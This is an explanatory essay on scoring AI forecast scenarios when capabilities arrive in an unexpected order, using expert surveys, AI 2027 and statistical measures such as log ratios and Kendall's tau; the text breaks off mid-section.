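# Scoring AI scenarios when capabilities arrive in an unexpected order

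## What is being scored when a forecast is a story?

A narrative scenario is a forecast written as one detailed, dated story of events. Since 2021, several people have written such scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI), setting out capabilities, company decisions and government reactions in sequence, and some of their dates have now passed. A story may get the speed of events about right but their order wrong, which is a problem that doesn't arise when grading a single yes-or-no prediction.

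Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster writes that AI will automate coding at the end of 2026 and prove a famous open conjecture at the end of 2027. The conjecture is proved first, and that part of the example is real. Zinner (2026) reports in *The Order We Assumed* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge chose the approach, and Anthropic's model Claude did much of the mathematics.

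Coding is less far along, at least on a strict definition. A leading AI company has an automated coder if it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, put Kokotajlo's even-odds date for an automated coder at mid-2028. The August sequel, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved the team's dates only slightly earlier. Suppose an automated coder arrives in late 2027 after all. Then both of the invented forecaster's milestones (events or capability levels whose arrival someone can date) will have arrived, each on the date forecast for the other.

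Many people would have made the same mistake. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic if an AI solved a Clay Millennium Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. They were treating such a solution as a signpost, an observable event, named in advance, that indicates which path the world is on.

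### Two scenarios and their claims for themselves

A probability forecast assigns a number to a single claim, such as a 70% chance that an event happens by a given date. A scenario describes one sequence of events, usually without giving probabilities for the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has written both kinds, told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that most forecasters avoid full stories because they are far less likely to be true. He defends stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting because filling in every step shows the writer which possibilities are consistent with each other. It also sometimes raises a question nobody had asked, such as what chatbots would come to say about themselves once huge numbers of people were asking them.

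In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year to 2026. He posted it on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. He complained that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs forwards. He wanted the most realistic trajectory he could manage, but acknowledged that he had kept some developments he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

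He also said that anyone who might later hold that divergence against him should produce their own scenario from 2021, equally detailed and more accurate. In effect, he was asking for a baseline, meaning a simple or widely shared forecast that a scenario must beat to show skill, though a rival story is an unusually demanding one. The request is fair up to a point, but few people write such stories, and a scenario could do worse than a simple extrapolation of trends even if no rival story existed.

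The second scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), appeared in April 2025. By then Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student specializing in AI hardware. The team also worked period by period, then discarded the draft and rewrote it, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, and later splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The team writes, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," but concedes that the scenario is one of many possible futures and that the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after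 it.

Its central milestones, with their dates in the race ending, are these:

| Milestone | Meaning | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
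| Artificial superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

*AI 2027* has no separate row for original mathematics, so the invented case above does not describe it. For each gap between rows, *AI 2027* estimates how long the step would take with only humans working on the software, then shortens that time by the speed-up expected from AI. The later dates therefore depend on the first. If the superhuman coder arrives a year late, the other three milestones should come later too, and a grader who records four errors has counted the same mistake four times.

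### The most likely year and the median

When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the modal year, the single most likely year for a milestone to arrive, from the median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The two can be years apart. If a forecast gives 2026 a 10% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 12%, and spreads the remaining 43% thinly over the following decades, the most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029.

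When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches top human experts across cognitive work) was 2027. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the start of the year, and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Several newspapers later compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the authors' change of mind look larger than it was. The AI Futures Project complained about this comparison.

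A grader could defensibly measure the speed of *AI 2027* against either the dates in the story or the dates its authors considered about as likely as not. An arrival that is a year late by the first measure may be on time by the second. The 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, has a similar but less visible gap. Kokotajlo later commented that his median when he wrote it was about 2029, although AI takes over in 2027 in his unfinished draft for that year. Loose summaries still blur this distinction. Introducing a November 2026 debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", and also that he gives odds of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert, before 2029. A grader can use the second statement much more easily than the first.

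### Why a whole story cannot be true or false

If a story has twenty independent details and its writer is 90% confident in each, the writer should expect eighteen to come true, which would be an excellent result. But the whole story is true only if all twenty details are, and the chance of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

A story made of likely steps can be improbable even when the steps depend on each other. Someone who works forward like Kokotajlo, and at each of twenty steps picks a continuation that is 90% likely given everything so far, multiplies the same numbers and gets the same 12%. Causal links between events keep the whole story probable only where they make the later steps almost certain once the earlier ones have happened.

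Readers tend to find a story more probable when it has more detail. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. In one test, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They were asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose the second option, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. When a different group was asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, the figure fell to 56%. Even among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the longer description as more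 likely.

The same pattern appeared in forecasts. In April 1982 the two psychologists asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Each student saw only one version of a question. Those who read about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it an average chance of 2.2%. Those who read about an earthquake in California causing a flood with the same death toll gave it 3.1%.

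Professionals did no better when Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July. Most were professional analysts, and many had experience of using scenarios. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension at 0.47% on average. That is more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. The average estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption was 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

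One objection to the Istanbul result is that no forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves, and the invasion may have given one group a route to the outcome that the other had not thought of. If so, the story was useful as a reminder of an overlooked risk, and the group that didn't see it gave the bare outcome too low a probability. The extra detail is still no reason to believe the whole scenario. The two psychologists accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they warned against using them as the main instrument for judging probability.

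They also found that the wording of a question can reduce the error. When respondents estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. The share fell to 25% when the questions were worded as "how many of the 100 participants", and to 11% when people also had to estimate the number of men over 55. Estimating the parts before the whole also seems sensible when grading a story, although these experiments tested predictions, not grades given afterwards.

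Still, a forecast is not better for being vague. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a forecast of 6% to 9% inflation can be worth more than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. A scenario full of dates can be wrong in more ways than a cautious one, so a grader who only counts errors will favor the cautious one.

### Pace, order, structural claims and specifics

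The solution is to grade the parts of a story separately. Pace is how fast milestones arrive overall, compared with the forecast. A grader can express it as a pace multiplier, which is actual speed divided by forecast speed, so 0.5 means half as fast as forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the multiplier for *AI 2027* at about 0.65, and later nearer 0.75. Order is the sequence in which milestones arrive, regardless of date. The simplest way to check it is to compare milestones two at a time and count the concordant pairs, those that arrived in the same order as forecast.

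A structural claim is about what causes or enables what, and it could hold even if every date is wrong. *AI 2027* depends on the structural claim that automated coding speeds up AI research, which then produces the better systems further down the table. Specifics are the dates, numbers, names and incidents that fill out such claims. One example is the choice of the board game Diplomacy, which AI masters in 2025 in Kokotajlo's first scenario but actually mastered in 2022. Kokotajlo made much the same distinction in his comment on *What 2026 looks like*, calling the underlying trends and models the skeleton and the story the flesh on it. Because an author who knows the results can reclassify a failed structural claim as a specific, graders should sort the claims before they look at the results.

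The invented forecast got the pace exactly right, but it got the order of its two milestones and both dates wrong. Whether it also got the structure wrong depends on what the forecaster meant. Zinner describes going back to a February forecast that treated some milestones as prerequisites for others, and asking how much of the sequence was necessary and how much only reflected how people do research now. If the invented forecaster believed that AI could not do original mathematics until it had automated coding, the Riemann proof refutes that belief. If the claim was only that automated coding would speed up AI research, the proof is barely evidence against it.

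Probability forecasts have a standard score, the Brier score: the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose the invented forecaster had given probabilities for the end of 2026:

- AI automates coding: forecast 0.8, outcome 0, squared gap 0.64.
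- AI proves a famous conjecture: forecast 0.2, outcome 1, squared gap 0.64.

The average is 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to both questions. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best expected score only by stating their real probabilities. Someone who is 70% sure of an event can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

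A story gives no probabilities to put into the formula, and reading each sentence as a claim of certainty is harsh. A detail may be the most likely of several options but have only a 40% chance of being right. Its expected score is then 0.60 if the grader reads it as certain, and 0.24 if the writer could state the 40%. Even with honest probabilities, the score depends heavily on the date in the question. If the forecaster had given each milestone a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, both forecasts would have come true, and the nearly perfect score of 0.01 would not have reflected the reversed order.

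## Have AI capabilities arrived in the order experts expected?

Two milestones can easily swap places by chance, so one reversal is weak evidence of how well a forecaster can predict order. Surveys of AI researchers allow a better test because the same people estimate dates for dozens of milestones at once. A grader can count how many milestones arrived by a given date, then check whether they were the ones the researchers had expected by then.

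The longest-running series of this kind began with a survey in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They were 21% of those contacted. The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Each respondent saw only some of them, so between 24 and 52 people considered each task. In one version of the question, respondents estimated how many years it would take until AI had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being able to do the task.

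### The right number of tasks, but not the right tasks

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded the list six and a half years later. This was difficult because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to, whether or not any lab chose to. To allow for that year, Levermore compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for February 2022, 5.5 years after the survey. He estimated that the experts had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that 10 had been achieved, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

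The experts' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better. Levermore then calculated how they would have scored with the same order but a different pace. If every predicted wait had been 1.5 times longer, the score would have been 0.27, according to the body of his post on the AI Impacts website (its summary has 0.26). If every wait had been 1.5 times shorter, it would have been 0.29. Smaller shifts, by a factor of 1.2, gave 0.25 and 0.24. The experts' own dates scored better than every faster or slower version he tried, so they deserve the credit he gives them on pace.

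Their order looks much less impressive. Sorting Levermore's 32 verdicts by the experts' median wait gives this:

| Median forecast in 2016 | Tasks | Happened by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 years | 8 | 4 |
| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 0 |
| 10 years | 15 | 6 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 0 |

Only four of the eight tasks in the top row were among the ten successes. If the tasks had arrived in the forecast order, all eight would have been, along with two from the row below. AI could win at poker, sort very long lists, group unfamiliar objects and answer simple factual questions. It had not beaten the best players of StarCraft or Angry Birds, learned Atari games in twenty minutes, or folded laundry as well as a shop assistant. The other six successes had median forecasts of ten years and included writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and answering questions that have no definite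 answer. Eight tasks picked at random from the list would include four or more successes about 19% of the time.

The Brier score doesn't show this because a forecaster can get a similar score just by getting the total right. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each one a 28% chance, which adds up to nine expected successes, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore warns that his method treats the experts harshly because he rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. The rounding doesn't explain their score, though, since interpolating linearly between the stated points to get a probability at 5.5 years also gives about 0.22.

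Levermore tested the order by randomly reassigning the experts' forecasts among the tasks, so that laundry might get the dates for poker. The score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would move fastest. But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the result was worse than average. Under his scoring method, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and between 5% and 12% of shuffles do at least as well as the experts' real order, depending on how one treats chances below 10%. So the experts probably knew something about the order, but this list isn't enough to show that they knew much.

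Some of the verdicts are also debatable. Levermore counted the high school history essay as not yet achieved, while the blogger Scott Alexander dated it to 2023, exactly the experts' median. Levermore could also see only what labs had disclosed, and a feasible milestone such as Angry Birds might go unreached because labs had lost interest in it. Such neglect can affect the order of milestones because it is unlikely to be spread evenly. Levermore's impression was that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, where companies were investing heavily, and slower in games and robotics.

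### When the forecast order depends on the question

Checking whether capabilities arrived in the expected order assumes that experts expected a particular order, but their forecasts depended on how they were asked. For each task, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year when AI would have a given chance of being able to do it, and others for the chance that AI could do it by a given year. The two methods should give consistent forecasts, but the second tended to produce later dates. In an example Levermore gives, respondents asked for a year said AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song within ten years, while those asked for a probability put the chance within ten years at 27.5%.

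The wording of the survey question moved the predicted dates of some tasks much further than others, so it affected the predicted order as well as the measured pace. On the medians that Levermore used, beating the best Go players after only as much practice as a human gets was 8.5 years away and transcribing speech was 10. The survey's published medians, which average the two wordings, put Go at 17.6 years and transcription at 7.8. Transcription came first, so the published medians had this pair in the right order and Levermore's did not. The broad result holds on the averaged medians too, since only four of their eight earliest tasks had happened by February 2023.

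Logic alone shows that the experts' order was wrong in one case. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, but gave 122 years for machines to be able to do the same for every occupation. Machines that can do every task can do the tasks in every occupation, so the second milestone should come no later than the first.

### Dates that slide forward

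The 2016 survey still looked good in hindsight. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted six milestones that the experts had expected too early and six too late, and found that only one, Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range. The repeat of the survey in summer 2022 changed his mind. It used the same wording and drew on the same two conferences, although only 45 of about 740 respondents had taken part before.

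By the time Alexander graded it, nine of the 32 milestones had happened, all earlier than the new median. The experts had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early. Some had happened before the survey. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat a group of poker players that included a World Series champion, yet the experts' median date for that milestone was 2027. Respondents may have suspected a trick, since nobody expects a survey to ask about things that have already happened, so Alexander also checked milestones met after the survey. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and three judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which the experts had predicted would take between four and ten years.

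He also compared the tasks the experts expected soonest with the ones AI had managed, and found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The task they expected first was again Angry Birds, which AI still had not managed.

That correlation is poor, but it rests on thin evidence. Five of the nine successes arrived with one product, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. The experts also gave 16 of the 32 tasks the same median date, 2027, which leaves little order to grade. Alexander's verdicts are inconsistent too. He marks speech transcription and constructing a new view of a filmed scene as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey, but as not achieved when he grades the 2022 one. The experts' predictions could correlate poorly with events over a period this short and still do better over twenty years.

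The many ties at five years may reflect how people answer such questions. Alexander suggests that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable, such as three years for something easy, five to ten for something of medium difficulty and fifty for something very hard, regardless of the current year. If so, forecast dates should move one year later for each year that passes. Between 2016 and 2022, the median task's date moved three years later, half the shift this would produce. In 2016 the experts expected AI to write high school essays in 2023, but in 2022, a few months before it could, they expected it to do so in 2025.

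This makes pace harder to measure. Experts who always answer "about six years" will seem accurate if they happen to be asked six years before a capability arrives, but not if they are asked six months before. The accurate total in the 2016 survey may be partly due to this kind of luck.

By contrast, the expected dates for three tasks moved much earlier, by 14 years for writing a bestselling novel, 24 for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 29 for proving publishable new theorems. The experts had moved mathematics up their order, but proving publishable theorems still had the latest date of all 32 tasks in 2022.

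AI Impacts, the group behind these surveys, ran another in October 2023. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants and kept nearly all the questions the same. However, the organisers invited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, according to their *FAQ*, so a date that moved between 2022 and 2023 may reflect a change in who answered as well as a change in opinion.

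### Mathematics came decades early

To meet the theorem milestone in the 2016 survey, AI had to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and also come up with the theorems. The median answer was 50 years, or 2066. Averaging the answers to the two wordings of the question gives about 2059. No other task on the list had a later date.

In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences, and it released the results in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the respondents' median date for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

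AI reached that point in less than two years. In May 2026, The Washington Post reported, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* adds that human researchers adapted the proof technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had settled hundreds of other open questions, according to Todd. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Zinner describes followed in November.

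In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, started a thread mocking inflated predictions about AI. It led to a wager in which he bet that AI could not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026.

A strict grader could still argue that AI has not met the 2016 milestone, because people posed the famous problems it solved and the wording requires AI to generate the theorems too. It is easier to argue that AI meets the "routinely" requirement. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, although only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Even if AI doesn't meet the strict version until 2030, it will have done so more than a generation earlier than experts expected.

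The researchers mostly misjudged when mathematics would advance relative to other capabilities. Faster AI progress overall explains little of the error. If AI in general had advanced one and a half times as fast as they expected in December 2024, a thirty-year wait would have shrunk to twenty, and the first such solution would have come around 2044.

A grader should look at the whole range of a forecast, however, not only its median. The 2016 respondents who gave a median of 50 years for publishable theorems also gave a 10% chance of reaching them within ten years, by 2026, so they considered what happened unlikely but possible. One such surprise is to be expected in a list of 32 tasks. The stronger evidence against their forecasts is that many of the tasks they expected sooner, in games and robotics, were behind schedule when Levermore and Alexander checked.

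### Close forecasts of a benchmark, distant forecasts of a breakthrough

Another set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. It includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people who did extremely well in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP*, published in November 2025, gives results for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030, meaning that AI could independently solve a typical problem that might take a PhD student several days.

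AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, a panel member. He had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, and 97% in 2030. The panel's experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2040, an easier test than solving one alone. The most optimistic quarter gave a chance of 81% or more, and the most pessimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. As late as June 2026, the median forecast of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, although that question also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

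Other people forecast the same benchmark very well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The best FrontierMath score was 2% when the survey opened and rose to 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Most LEAP panellists, who answered later in 2025, expected a lower score even by the end of 2026.

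The two groups were very different. The 421 came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting one year ahead, from a score that had just jumped. Their success shows that people could foresee how fast scores on a mathematics benchmark would rise, but not that they foresaw what a high score would lead to. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having original insights. That structural claim was wrong, and a forecast of the benchmark alone could not have revealed the error.

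AI beat LEAP's forecasts in programming as well as mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert, answering in late 2025, expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. Todd puts the score at 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Mathematical capabilities therefore arrived early partly because the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress in general. But its forecasts for programming were off by a year or two, while those for solving a great unsolved mathematical problem were off by decades.

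### Ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, made a smaller list that is easier to inspect. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five fields, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she put at about 20%. She graded them in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, which sometimes disagreed with each other.

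| Field | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but done in spirit |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
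| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass at a festival | Not done, but possible by December |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |

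Cotra judged that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, playing and designing games a bit ahead, and logistics and video roughly on track. Overall, she thought AI was reaching these tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. A crude count is consistent with that estimate. Her probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of December, which at a steady pace would mean about three by mid-August. There had been four by then, if the mathematics paper counts.

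It is doubtful whether the prediction about the paper came true. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper unaided. She counted the prediction as met in spirit because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she made it. A grader who held her to the wording would count three successes and find no sign of unusually fast progress.

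Cotra picked the tasks to have equal probabilities, so she didn't forecast that any field would come before another, and mathematics could arrive first without contradicting her. The useful evidence is how far apart the fields turned out to be. She had thought AI about equally likely to produce a publishable mathematics paper and to plan a wedding by December. By August AI had arguably done the mathematics, but she hadn't heard of a wedding that AI had planned from start to finish, and she was sure she would have heard of the first one. She expects poor reliability and judgement to be a serious handicap in a real project of that size.

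### Do easily specified milestones favour AI?

Cotra warns in a footnote that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. This could affect almost any list of milestones, since a forecaster needs events that a grader can recognise. If someone can state a task in a sentence and check the result automatically, a developer can also train and test a model on it thousands of times. A list of such tasks will make AI progress look faster than it is on work with vague goals and slow feedback.

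Her own results fit this explanation. A computer can check a proof, but a wedding depends on caterers, relatives and the weather, and nobody can rerun it to see what went wrong. Epoch AI similarly says that benchmark tasks for AI research are much tidier than real research on millions of lines of code. The 421 forecasters were mostly right about benchmark scores and had mixed results on real-world effects.

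But the same forecasters underestimated revenue, a messy outcome that depends on millions of customers finding AI useful for tasks that nobody has specified in advance. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. However, they overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

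The 2016 list fits the explanation even less well. Angry Birds, StarCraft and Atari games all have a score that a program can read, yet AI was late on all of them. Giving good answers to questions without a definite answer is hard to specify and mark, yet AI managed it years ahead of the median. Neglect by the labs may explain why AI was late on some of the games, but it can't explain why AI was early on the open-ended questions.

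Ease of specification is therefore a good reason to distrust the overall pace that a list of milestones suggests, but it only partly explains the order. It also doesn't excuse the experts' forecast about mathematics, because anyone in 2016 could have seen that proofs are easier to check than laundry. The experts still put theorems last, perhaps because they ranked tasks by their difficulty for people.

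Whatever the cause, fields move at such different speeds that the measured pace of AI progress depends on which tasks are on the list. Cotra would have found AI roughly on schedule if she had asked only about parties, weddings and films, and well ahead of schedule if she had included five mathematics tasks and no weddings.

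## How can errors of pace and errors of order be measured separately?

Suppose a scenario forecasts five milestones, A to E, at six-month intervals. The table compares this forecast with two invented outcomes. In the shuffled world, one milestone arrives on each forecast date, but never the one forecast for that date. In the slow world, the milestones arrive in the forecast order but at 65% of the forecast pace, which is about the figure Lifland and Kokotajlo first gave for *AI 2027*.

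| Milestone | Forecast month | Shuffled world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 9.2 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 18.5 |
| C | 18 | 30 | 27.7 |
| D | 24 | 18 | 36.9 |
| E | 30 | 24 | 46.2 |

A grader who checks the forecast at month 18 will look for A, B and C, which were due by then. The forecast scores two out of three in the shuffled world, where A and B have arrived, and one in the slow world, where only A has. If the scenario's main claim was that each milestone leads to the next, the forecaster was right in the slow world and wrong in the shuffled one, yet the forecast scores higher in the shuffled world. The result also depends too much on the date of the check, since B arrives in the slow world two weeks later and would have made the scores equal.

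### Measuring pace with ratios

A better way to measure pace is to divide each milestone's actual wait by its forecast wait, counting both from the date of the forecast. In the shuffled world the ratio is 2 for A, which took twice as long as forecast, and 0.5 for B, which took half as long. These ratios average 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the milestones were late overall. Taking the natural logarithm of each ratio before averaging fixes this. A milestone that arrives on time gets 0, while A gets 0.69 and B gets −0.69, so A and B average 0.

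The log ratios for the five milestones in the shuffled world are 0.69, −0.69, 0.51, −0.29 and −0.22. Their mean is 0, so the pace was exactly as forecast. Their standard deviation is 0.52, so a milestone was typically early or late by a factor of about 1.7 (e^0.52).

In the slow world, every milestone took 1.54 times as long as forecast, so every log ratio is 0.43 and the spread is 0. The pace multiplier is 1 divided by 1.54, or 0.65. The mean log ratio measures the error in pace, and the spread measures the error in order.

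Ratios have a weakness when the forecast wait is short. A milestone due in one month that takes two gets the same log ratio as one due in five years that takes ten, although the one-month delay may only reflect a late product launch. A grader may reasonably exclude milestones that were due almost immediately, as long as the rule for excluding them doesn't depend on how they turned out.

### Measuring order by counting pairs

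The spread can also be large when the order is perfect. In a third outcome, the late start, A arrives a year late and the others follow at the forecast intervals, in months 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42. A takes three times as long as forecast but E only 1.4 times as long, so the log ratios have a spread of 0.27 even though the milestones arrive in the forecast order.

To measure order alone, a grader can ignore the dates and compare the milestones two at a time. Five milestones make ten pairs. In the shuffled world, they arrive in the order B, A, D, E, C. Seven pairs are in the predicted order, or concordant, and three are reversed, or discordant: A and B, C and D, and C and E. Kendall's tau, which Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. In this case, tau is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. A perfect order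 gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and random orders average 0.

| | Shuffled world | Slow world | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace multiplier | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Spread of log ratios | 0.52 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Discordant pairs | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

With only five milestones, the shuffled world's tau of 0.4 is weak evidence that the forecaster knew anything about the order. If all 120 possible orders were equally likely, 24% of them would give a tau at least that high. (Levermore attempted this comparison with a single shuffle.) To get a result that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, the forecaster would need a perfect order or one with a single pair of neighbouring milestones swapped. With twenty milestones, a tau of at least 0.4 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

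Tau also treats every discordant pair alike, whether the milestones swapped places by a day or by ten years, and whether the forecaster was sure of their order or thought either order equally likely. The spread of the log ratios reflects the size of the errors, but a grader needs probabilities to account for the forecaster's confidence.

### Splitting the score of a probability forecast

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but higher log scores are better. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 1 scores 0, and lower probabilities give increasingly negative scores.

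Its great advantage for this purpose is that it splits exactly into a score for the order and a score for the dates. The chance that milestones arrive on particular dates equals the chance that they arrive in that order, multiplied by the chance of those dates given the order. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log p(dates) = log p(order) + log p(dates given order)

This needs no assumption about how AI develops. The dates determine the order, so the formula is just the definition of conditional probability.

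The forecaster needs a probability for every possible order, and few people would want to write down 120 of them. The Plackett–Luce model produces them all from one number per milestone. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) trace the model to Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first from all the items and then from those that remain.

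For milestones, the number is a rate, meaning the chance that a milestone arrives in the next short interval if it hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a forecaster gives A, B and C rates in the proportion 3:2:1. A arrives first with probability 3/6, and B then arrives before C with probability 2/3, so the order ABC has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The order CAB has probability 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10. Someone who knew nothing about the order would give each of the six possible orders a probability of 1/6, so the forecaster does better than chance if ABC happens and worse if CAB happens.

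Now suppose the three milestones arrive in the order ABC, after 2, 6 and 12 years, and compare three forecasters who assume constant rates.

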